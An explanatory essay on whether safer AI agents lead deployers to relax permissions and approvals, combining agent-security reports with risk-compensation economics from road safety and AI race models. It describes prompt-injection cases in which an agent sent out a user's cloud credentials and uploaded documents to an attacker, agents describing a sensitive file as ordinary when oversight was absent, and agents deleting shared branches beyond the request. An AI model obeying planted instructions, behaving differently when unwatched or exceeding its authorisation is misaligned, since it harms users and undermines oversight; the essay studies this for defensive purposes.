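# Do Safer AI Models Lead Deployers to Relax Their Own Safeguards?

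## What it means to relax safeguards around a safer model

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, teaches it caution, such as asking before it deletes something. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the model, limits the damage it can do by deciding what it can access and who checks on it. If deployers respond to a more cautious model by dropping their own checks, they undo some of the safety the provider added. Economists have argued about the same problem in cars since the 1970s, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers of safer cars largely offset the improvement by driving more dangerously.

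A software developer's blog post, *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, describes relaxing safeguards around a coding agent in steps. The developer stopped writing code when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and stopped reviewing it when Opus 4.5 came out that November. After Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, the developer began running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the setting the post is named after, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. The same developer has a team of smaller models click through test copies of websites, and expects that they "should ask before doing anything non-reversable".

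The developer turned off the approvals as the models got better, but first built a separate user account for the agent. The agent cannot change files outside its own and shared folders, most of its credentials are read-only, and its browser holds none of the developer's logins. The website testers get credentials that can do little harm, in case they act without asking. The developer's motive was mostly speed. They kept asking "Why am I the limiting factor here?" and trusted the new models largely for their competence, which is different from caution. It's hard to tell from this one case whether a safer model led the developer to relax any safeguards.

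### Tendencies and limits

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse, to ask first, and to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page (an attack known as prompt injection). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that defences inside the model shape what an agent tends to do but not what it is able to do. On one prompt injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to its responses, the figure was 5 to 6%.

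A model's disposition can also be strong and still fail in a particular case. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to catch actions that the user did not want, but this instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak, as would a file system in which the agent couldn't see the credentials.

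Dispositions also depend on context, including whether oversight is present. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests agents on the same request under different circumstances. Among cases that agents had handled safely, 52% turned unsafe once the testers removed oversight from the scenario. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was one in five. In one example, most of the models recognised a file as sensitive when oversight was present, but described the same file as ordinary marketing contacts when it was absent. Models with extra safety tuning showed no consistent advantage. These are constructed scenarios, so the 52% figure does not predict the rate in real deployments. Still, a deployer who removes supervision because an agent behaved well under it is relying on evidence from conditions that no longer apply.

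External safeguards are the controls outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, separates two of them. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy sets when the agent must show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Here, a permission is anything the agent can do without asking. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also cover any script or program the agent's commands start. Other safeguards work after the agent acts, such as monitoring, which records what it did, and backups, which let someone undo it.

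*The Missing Boundary* (2026) shows the benefit of limiting which actions an agent can take. It tested five models on tasks in six kinds of workplace setting, varying how hard the task pushed the agent towards its goal, whether the constraints on the agent had degraded, and whether it could execute an unsafe action. Over 1,200 runs, loss of control clustered where the constraints had degraded and the agent could execute an unsafe action, and never occurred where it couldn't execute one. That last result is close to true by definition, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. But it holds for all five models, whatever their training, and a model's disposition can't guarantee the same.

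Limits also fail, usually because someone set them in the wrong place. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork could reach only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, and Anthropic concedes that the sandbox worked as designed.

Automated review falls between a tendency and a limit. A separate model, rather than a person, reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. The reviewer counts as an external safeguard because it sits outside the agent, but it is also a model and misses some actions it should block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested its reviewer on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. In a typical case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and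 the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. The reviewer allowed 17% of the 52 actions. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, and Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

### How a deployer relaxes

The most obvious way to relax safeguards is to give the model wider permissions. A year before Anthropic wrote its account of containment, it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives Claude that access routinely.

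A deployer can also cut the number of approvals by switching the agent to auto-approve, so that it acts without prompts, or by writing rules that exempt certain commands. These rules can be much broader than they look. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with the word "python", which in practice lets the agent run any program it writes. One user had exempted the command that launches a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

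People can also relax a safeguard by leaving every approval prompt switched on but no longer reading them, which no settings file records. Users of Claude Code accept well over 90% of prompts, but this is only weak evidence that they have stopped reading, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would accept too.

Removing the sandbox is a separate step from removing approvals. Codex can run with approvals off and the sandbox on, in which case the agent doesn't ask for permission but still can't leave its folder. It can also run with neither, a combination OpenAI labels "not recommended".

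Finally, a deployer can keep every control in place but give the agent more important work. For example, an approval prompt that once protected a scratch project may now protect a customer database. This is probably the hardest form of relaxation to detect, since the safeguards themselves have not changed.

Deployers can drop one control without accepting more risk if another takes its place. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that the agent can run inside it unattended, and argues that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight. The developer with the restricted account made the same trade. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue more generally that when nobody watches each step, checking moves into permissions, logs, stopping points and means of repair. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring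 logs, 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a bad action. The sample is hand-picked and covers only what the builders published, so the missing parts may exist in private. In the public record, though, checking has moved mostly into logs, where someone can read about a mistake afterwards.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training has reduced the likelihood, while wider access has increased the possible damage. In a hypothetical example, an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, at an average cost of $1,000, so the expected loss is $1 per task. Better training cuts the frequency to once in 10,000 tasks, which lowers the loss to 10 cents, a gain of 90 cents. The deployer then widens the agent's access, which raises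 the average cost of an accident to $5,500 and the expected loss to 55 cents. The offset is the share of the gain cancelled by riskier use, in this case half. If the average accident cost $10,000, the offset would be full, and above that the deployer would lose more to accidents than before the model became safer.

Deployers might relax safeguards around a safer model because of risk compensation, in which people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer or seems to have. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that AI companies may have done this themselves by releasing more capable models once training on human feedback had made them more reliable. If compensation drives relaxation, deployers should widen access when they come to believe that a model is safer, whether or not they are right. In formal theory, the added risk can offset anything from a small part of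 the safety gain to more than all of it. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes the stronger claim that people adjust until risk returns to a level they accept. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, treats compensation as a description of what people do and homeostasis as a proposed mental mechanism that restores a preferred level of perceived risk. Evidence that people compensate is therefore not enough to show that this mechanism exists.

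Crowding out is easy to confuse with compensation, but *Notes on risk compensation* separates the two. Crowding out occurs when a deployer cuts its own safety effort because someone else now supplies it. The agent may keep the same access and do the same tasks. A likely example is Garner Health, which made Anthropic's automated review the default for all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands. Whether that made Garner Health less safe depends on how good the lists were. Under crowding out, a deployer's controls should shrink when the provider adds an overlapping control, even if the underlying model stays the same.

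Complacency and habituation involve no decision. Automation complacency is weaker monitoring of a machine that usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when a person's other tasks compete with the machine for attention. Modern agent work fits that description fairly well, since the developer who skips permissions keeps six agent windows open per project. Habituation is declining attention to a repeated signal, and it does not depend on what the person thinks of the machine. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* links this "warning fatigue" to the brain's weaker response to a stimulus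 it has already encountered. Under both accounts, attention should decline gradually with exposure, not drop suddenly on the day a new model arrives. A safer model could still increase complacency indirectly, because its supervisor would go longer without seeing anything go wrong.

A deployer who relaxes a safeguard may also be right to do so. Recalibration is warranted when the control has too little left to catch to justify the attention it takes. The deployer should rely on measured performance, proceed task by task, and restore the control if the measurements get worse. Anthropic made automated review the default after comparing it with human approval in tests and in real sessions, and it still advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves. That is at least the right form for a recalibration, though the company also gains when its agents run for longer. Recalibration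 is hard to distinguish from compensation, because a sensible deployer may well accept some extra risk to get much more work done. To tell them apart, it is useful to examine what the control was still catching when the deployer dropped it.

If convenience and competition drive relaxation, deployers would remove the control however safe the model was. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under Claude Code's original settings, nobody could start a large task and walk away, so some developers bypassed the checks. Trębacz and colleagues say the same friction leads users to switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. If so, relaxation should be greatest where interruptions are most frequent or rivals move fastest. It should also partly reverse when a less disruptive control becomes available, even if the model stays the same.

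| Explanation | Why the control weakens | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Riskier use now looks affordable | Access and stakes rise with perceived safety | Deployers who believe a model is safer use it just as before |
| Crowding out | The provider already supplies the safety | Deployers cut their own controls when the provider adds one | Deployers keep controls that overlap with the provider's |
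| Complacency and habituation | Attention fades without a decision | Checking declines with exposure and workload, under unchanged settings | Attention holds steady through long uneventful use |
| Warranted recalibration | The control has less left to catch | Relaxation follows measured safety and reverses when it worsens | The discarded control was still stopping serious errors |
| Convenience or competition | The control costs time | The control goes whatever the model's safety | People tolerate the same prompts from a model they trust less |

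These explanations can all be true of one deployer at the same time, so a count of people who turned off their approvals is little evidence that safer models caused it. Evidence from roads, laboratories or usage logs matters here to the extent that it favors one row of the table over another. Model releases make the explanations harder to separate because a new model is usually more cautious, more competent and faster all at once, and Anthropic notes that more capable models also get better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. The developer's three steps each followed a release, as compensation and recalibration would both predict, but the stated motive was speed, and the restricted account took over part of the job that the approvals had done. Separating the explanations would require two groups of deployers with the same agent, tasks and number of prompts, who differ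 only in how safe they believe the model to be.

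## When theory predicts that a safer system will be used more dangerously

Engineering studies of the time estimated that US highway deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices the law required, but they assumed that people in safer cars drove just as before. Sam Peltzman disputed that assumption in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). He argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, and that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In return they got what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and anything else a driver can have only by giving up some safety.

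LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* presents a simple model of this argument. Driving intensity equals the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts, so a car that is twice as safe allows twice the intensity at the same risk. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and picks the risk r that maximises (1 − r) × intensity. With safety features at 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The chapter uses unrealistically high numbers to make its graph readable.) If the safety features double, the driver maximises (1 − r) × 2r, and the best r is still 50%. Intensity doubles and the risk stays the same, so the more intense driving fully offsets the safety gain. An engineer would have expected intensity to stay at 0.5 and the risk to fall to 25%.

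In this model, better safety features reduce the risk added by driving more intensely, so the driver does more of it, which raises risk. The features also leave the driver better off, and people who are better off usually want more safety too. With this formula for the driver's preferences, the two effects on risk cancel exactly. With another formula, the offset could be smaller or larger. Peltzman makes the same concession in an interview with Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He calls his 1975 statistics "a primitive piece of work", but says his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

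### A target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat, with the accepted level of risk as the setting. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and adjust their driving if the two differ. Their adjustments produce the next year's accidents, which change how risky the roads seem, and the drivers adjust again. This loop doesn't change the level of risk they accept. The theory therefore predicts that drivers given safer cars will drive less cautiously, and that the accident rate will eventually return to its earlier level.

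The same article describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly as today's. Smokers who limit their smoking only for their health would smoke twice as much, fewer people would quit, and more would start. Deaths from smoking would rise, and people would then cut down on other unhealthy habits until their overall risk returned to its previous level. Wilde concluded that only measures that make people want to be safer, such as rewards for accident-free work, can permanently lower the accident rate.

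The risk Peltzman's drivers end up with results from a trade-off rather than a target, so it can rise or fall when the terms of the trade-off change. Wilde's drivers return to their target however safe the car is, so in the long run the offset is always full. A full offset in the data wouldn't show that Wilde was right, though, because the driver in the textbook model also keeps the risk at exactly 50% without having a target. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, calls Wilde's theory plausible but untestable, since nobody can measure a target level of risk. Wilde also allows the target to rise when risky behaviour becomes more rewarding. A new AI model is usually both safer and more useful, so almost any change in how people use it would be compatible with his theory. Peltzman's theory is more useful here because he specifies what the offset depends on.

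### Trammell's model

Philip Trammell wrote *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) to work out when the offset should be large. His example is an AI lab deciding how capable a system to release, but the formula fits anyone who deploys something that will either go well or end in a disaster of fixed cost. It has three quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work that other people have already put into the system.
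- C is how far the user pushes the system, measured by how much the user gains if nothing goes wrong.
- k is the value of not using the system at all, on a scale where the disaster is worth 0.

The chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−C/S). It equals 1 when nobody uses the system, falls as use expands, and rises with safety work. If the user avoids disaster, the payoff is C + k. The expected payoff is therefore

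exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Differentiating with respect to C gives exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S, so the user chooses C = S − k. If S is less than k, the system is too dangerous to be worth using and the best choice is C = 0.

Substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives exp(−(S − k)/S), or exp(−1 + k/S). When k = 0, this is exp(−1), about 0.37, for any S, so wider use fully offsets the safety work. When k is above 0, k/S shrinks as S grows, so safety work lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 1 towards 0.37. Safety work raises the chance of survival only when k is negative, meaning that the user would rather have the disaster than go without the system.

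The result follows from how the user weighs a larger payoff against a lower chance of survival. Using the system slightly more raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Doubling S halves the second rate, so the user increases C until the first has also halved, which happens when C + k has doubled. If k is positive, C must more than double, so C/S rises and the chance of survival falls.

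Take k = 1 and let safety work rise from 2 to 4.

| Case | S | C | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Safer system, same use | 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Safer system, user chooses freely | 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| Safer system, C cannot exceed 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.72 |

With use unchanged, the improvement would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by 17 percentage points. Wider use lowers it by 31 points, an offset of nearly 180%. The user's expected payoff still rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so they aren't making a mistake by giving up the extra safety for something they wanted more.

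The last row has a ceiling on C, and the offset there is only about half. Trammell thinks ceilings are common, and gives aircraft as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from flying recklessly. Without a ceiling, the exact survival formula matters less than one might expect. Under the alternative 1 − C²/S, a little use is almost harmless, but with k = 0 the user's chance of survival still doesn't depend on S, and is always two thirds. This happens because safety work lets the user go further at the same risk. An improvement that protected only cautious users wouldn't have this effect.

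### Reading C as permissions

For a deployer, C can stand for an agent's permissions. It is zero when there is no agent, and it rises as the deployer lets the agent edit files, use production credentials and act without approval prompts. S is the safety the provider has trained into the model. k is almost certainly positive, because a company that uses no agent and keeps its database is better off than one that loses it. In theory, deployers will therefore more than offset added safety by granting more permissions, unless they are close to a ceiling.

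*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same choice using principal–agent theory, the economics of delegating work to someone with different aims or information. Wider permissions save the deployer some of the effort of monitoring, but more actions can go wrong. So part of the deployer's gain from a higher C is time saved on checking, which was the main attraction for the developer who skipped permissions.

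Trammell's model fits AI agents imperfectly in several ways. Its disaster is a single event that does the same damage however far the user pushed the system. Agents fail repeatedly, their failures can usually be recovered from, and wider permissions mostly increase the damage per failure. Even so, deployers can still fully offset a safety improvement by granting more access. Suppose an agent fails with frequency p, each failure causes damage a equal to its level of access, and the benefit of access is log a. The deployer maximises log a − p × a, which gives a = 1/p. The expected loss, p × a, is then 1 whatever p is. The offset is partial if the benefits of access level off faster than a logarithm, and more than full if they level off more slowly. For a coding agent they might level off quite fast, because access to the customer database adds little to an agent whose job is fixing the website's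 layout.

The formula exp(−C/S) also implies that each extra unit of use carries the same risk, whatever has happened so far. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for agents. For example, a coding agent might misread a failing test and edit the wrong file, and the misleading output would then make its next diagnosis worse. The paper cites experiments in which mistakes planted in a model's earlier steps lowered its accuracy on later ones, though not in the tested versions that reason before answering. Where early errors do make later ones more likely, a deployer who judges an agent by short tasks will underestimate the risk of leaving it unsupervised on a long one.

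Trammell's user also bears all the harm from a disaster, but many deployers would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse or hard to trace. Peltzman made a similar point about pedestrians, who get no protection from a driver's seat belt. A deployer whose customers would suffer most of the damage from a leak will choose a higher C than one who would bear all of it.

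Finally, Trammell deliberately left the deployer's own safety effort out of the model to separate compensation from crowding out. Athey and colleagues (2020) studied that effort directly. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises their work, workers have less reason to gather information when an AI often makes the decision for them, and they "fall asleep at the wheel". An organisation that depends on what those workers notice may do best to leave the decision with them, or even to invest less in making the AI reliable, although the AI predicts better than they do. In this account, workers pay less attention because it is no longer worth the effort, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from automation complacency.

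### Restraint, belief and delay

A reader of Trammell's essay objected that compensation can occur only if people are exercising "meaningful restraint" that they could relax. If they already use AI about as aggressively as they would if it were perfectly safe, safety improvements won't lead them to use it more aggressively, so safety work is simply good. The commenter thought this was true of AI at the time and might always be. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected restraint to become more important once AI offered enormous benefits and large risks.

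Deployers now differ a lot in how tightly they restrict their agents. Anthropic still had restrictions to relax when it gave Claude access that it had once refused. Developers who had already bypassed Claude Code's approval prompts could not relax that safeguard any further, though they could still hand the agent more important work. The objection therefore implies, oddly, that a careless deployer should get nearly the full benefit of a safer model, while a careful one, such as a bank that keeps its agents in a sandbox, has the most room to offset that benefit by relaxing its safeguards.

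People also respond to the safety they perceive. Suppose that in the example above S stays at 2, but the user comes to believe it is 4. The user raises C to 3, and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 0.61 to 0.22. If S rises to 4 and the user doesn't notice, C stays at 1 and the chance rises to 0.78. Overestimating an improvement is more dangerous than steady overconfidence. Someone who always thinks a system is twice as safe as it is runs more risk throughout, but Trammell shows that this doesn't change whether extra safety work helps or backfires.

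*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens don't. An agent's resistance to prompt injection is probably more like the windscreen, since most users never see an attack fail. A drop in visible mistakes is more like the brakes. But providers also publish their test results, so deployers can learn about injection resistance without seeing it in use. A deployer who remembers that a single injection attempt rarely succeeds, but forgets that repeated attempts succeed much more often, could easily relax their safeguards too much.

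Users also take time to adjust, and until they do, they benefit from the added safety. Trammell gives this as one reason the measured offset is usually partial. In Wilde's theory, the delay occurs because people must see the accident rate change before they respond to it. He cites Sweden's switch to driving on the right, after which serious accidents fell sharply and then returned to trend as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

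With agents, the delay is probably much shorter for loosening controls than for tightening them. A deployer can turn off approval prompts in seconds but can take far longer to learn that this was a mistake. If an agent fails badly once in 10,000 tasks and the deployer runs 50 tasks a day, the first bad failure will take 200 days on average. By then the provider may well have released another model. Wilde's thermostat would work poorly under these conditions, and most deployers would be setting permissions based on reputation and the absence of failures so far.

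### Competition

So far we have considered a user with no rivals. Modeling Cooperation built a web app to explore a model by Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) in which companies compete to build a powerful technology. Each company faces a safety-performance tradeoff, a curve showing the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve outward, so every company could be safer without losing performance. But each can also try to beat the others by building something more powerful at the old level of risk, or at a higher one, which can eliminate the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

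The model also includes what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the point at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. For companies already at the boundary, a safety improvement always reduces risk. For companies well below it, improvements may not increase overall safety until they are large enough to bring every company up to the boundary. As with the restraint objection, safety research helps most where companies were not being careful anyway.

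Guest and colleagues (2023) call risk compensation in AI the "dangerous valley" problem, and the name suits Trammell's example with the ceiling. With k = 1 and C capped at 1.5, nobody uses the system while S is below 1, so there are no disasters. As S rises from 1 to 2.5, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 0.55. C then stays at its ceiling, so further increases in S raise the chance again. At S = 2 the chance is 0.61, and an improvement from there raises it only if S ends up above 3. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds something similar for subsidies in a race between developers. Supporting a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but supporting one that is only somewhat more so can often be harmful.

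Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree less than they seem to about how likely an offset of more than 100% is. Modeling Cooperation says it is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell's model has no winner, so it doesn't need the second condition, but it does need something close to the first. He takes the possibility seriously but guesses that the offset is usually partial.

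Competition can also increase risk even when safety doesn't improve. If a company's rivals all use agents, going without one becomes less comfortable, which in Trammell's terms lowers k. At S = 2, a fall in k from 1 to 0 raises C from 1 to 2 and cuts the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.61 to 0.37. Anyone who saw only that the company had given its agent wider permissions could easily mistake this for risk compensation.

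Recent models of the race between AI developers differ on what more safety would do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what current safety methods can handle. The companies race perpetually if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, so making disasters less likely could restart a race that fear had stopped. But faster progress in safety methods favours a slower pace in the same model, so the effect depends on which kind of safety improves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

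Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs with illustrative numbers. In the baseline, each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% lowers that chance to 53.6% if they keep racing. A common rule on how much they spend on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves. Companies that deploy agents don't share the risk of a single catastrophe as these labs do, but they too can lose customers to a faster rival, and a safer model doesn't remove that pressure.

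*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) does model the provider and deployer separately, with one company creating a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapting it for a particular use. A weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards for both improve safety and performance. Providers can apparently relax their safeguards too, doing less because the law has made the deployer do more.

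Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a race of this kind between pairs of participants recruited online, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round the players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

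People often chose Unsafe in all three groups, including the one where a winner who always played Unsafe had a 90% chance of losing everything. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A participant's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so and when they were falling behind. These last patterns come from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, so they need to be replicated.

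The experiment did not find significant risk compensation. When the maximum risk fell from 90% to 60%, people didn't use the technology significantly more dangerously. That could be because so many of them were already playing Unsafe that there was little room for an increase. The experiment also doesn't establish that competition caused the risk-taking, since every participant had a rival. But if deployers resemble these players, a company will drop its approval prompts when it sees a competitor do so, whether or not its own model has become safer.

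## Evidence from roads, racing and medicine

To measure an offset, researchers compare the expected gain in safety, which assumes people behave as before, with the actual gain. If engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10% and deaths fall by 6%, the offset is 40%. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, sorts road measures by this comparison, with results ranging from a larger gain than expected to actual harm. The expected gain is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the same drivers in the same year without the guardrail. Most disputes over compensation are about how accurate that estimate is.

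### Peltzman and his critics

Peltzman used US accident figures for 1947 to 1972 to estimate how the death rate before regulation had varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, according to Vrolix's (2006) literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. He then used those relationships to project the death rate for the years after the rules took effect. Actual deaths roughly matched the projection, so he concluded that the rules had saved no lives overall. The year-by-year figures suggested that fewer people were dying in cars, while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents were increasing, as one would expect if drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks. But according to the abstract reprinted by LibreTexts, this pattern did not appear in his cross-sectional data, which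 compared places instead of years.

This projection depends on the equation behind it. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with his reply, objects that he chose some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated, and that he left out important factors. When the critics rebuilt his time-series equations, they found them too unstable for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

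Later studies with better data found a smaller offset than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and accounted for car weight, the share of driving on rural roads and motorways, and truck traffic. They found that regulation was associated with some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman's finding of a full offset therefore seems to be a product of his data and method. These results don't rule out a small offset, though, because one would be hard to detect in national totals.

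### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts offer a neater test, because a belt can't protect anyone outside the car. If belted drivers become careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise, and some early studies found that they did. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. According to Vrolix, Harvey and Durbin were careful not to attribute the increases to belts, since other things could have changed at the same time.

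Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better design. US states adopted their laws in different years, so they could compare states while allowing for national trends. They also had figures on belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997, mostly from observers who counted at junctions. Earlier studies that used such figures could be misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced. They reproduced some of the earlier findings of compensation, but these disappeared after the correction.

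Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of US seat belt laws estimated that each percentage point of extra belt use saved 136 lives a year, and found no significant effect on deaths among people outside the car. It estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal government expected 5,536. The gap seems more likely to come from an overestimate by the government than from careless driving by people who felt safer wearing belts. Careless driving would have had to cancel between a half and three quarters of the expected benefit, and on that scale it should have killed more pedestrians too.

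Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most of the estimates for people outside the car were again close to zero. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside the car. During Cohen and Einav's period, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year, and even a pessimistic 10% rise in deaths outside the car would add 500, less than a fifth of the number saved.

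Experiments suggest that seat belts change some people's driving. Vrolix describes one in which people drove go-carts round a course with or without a belt, and those who started without one sped up when they put it on. In a Dutch study on a 105 km motorway route, drivers who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when the experimenters made them wear one. However, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites a test-track study in which neither putting a belt on nor taking it off changed people's speed. If there is an effect, it probably comes from the contrast with driving unprotected. Only deployers who remember an older, clumsier model can feel a similar contrast.

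### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. People who choose to buy them may already be riskier drivers, which makes ordinary sales data hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and their colleagues avoided this problem by following a Munich taxi fleet in which drivers were randomly given otherwise identical cars with or without the new brakes.

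The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The drivers' behaviour probably offset the benefit. Those with anti-lock brakes drove faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. In a further year of records, they also had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

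The offset was roughly full when measured by the number of accidents, but smaller when measured by harm, because the accidents that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. This is the best evidence here for a large offset, since the trial was randomised and recorded how the drivers behaved as well as how often they crashed. A non-randomised study of taxis in Oslo found something similar. Drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for other drivers.

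A net effect of zero doesn't always mean that people compensated. Evans and Gerrish, whose work Vrolix also reviews, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the car behind had ordinary brakes and couldn't stop as quickly. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which does suggest that their drivers took more risks.

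### Racing drivers

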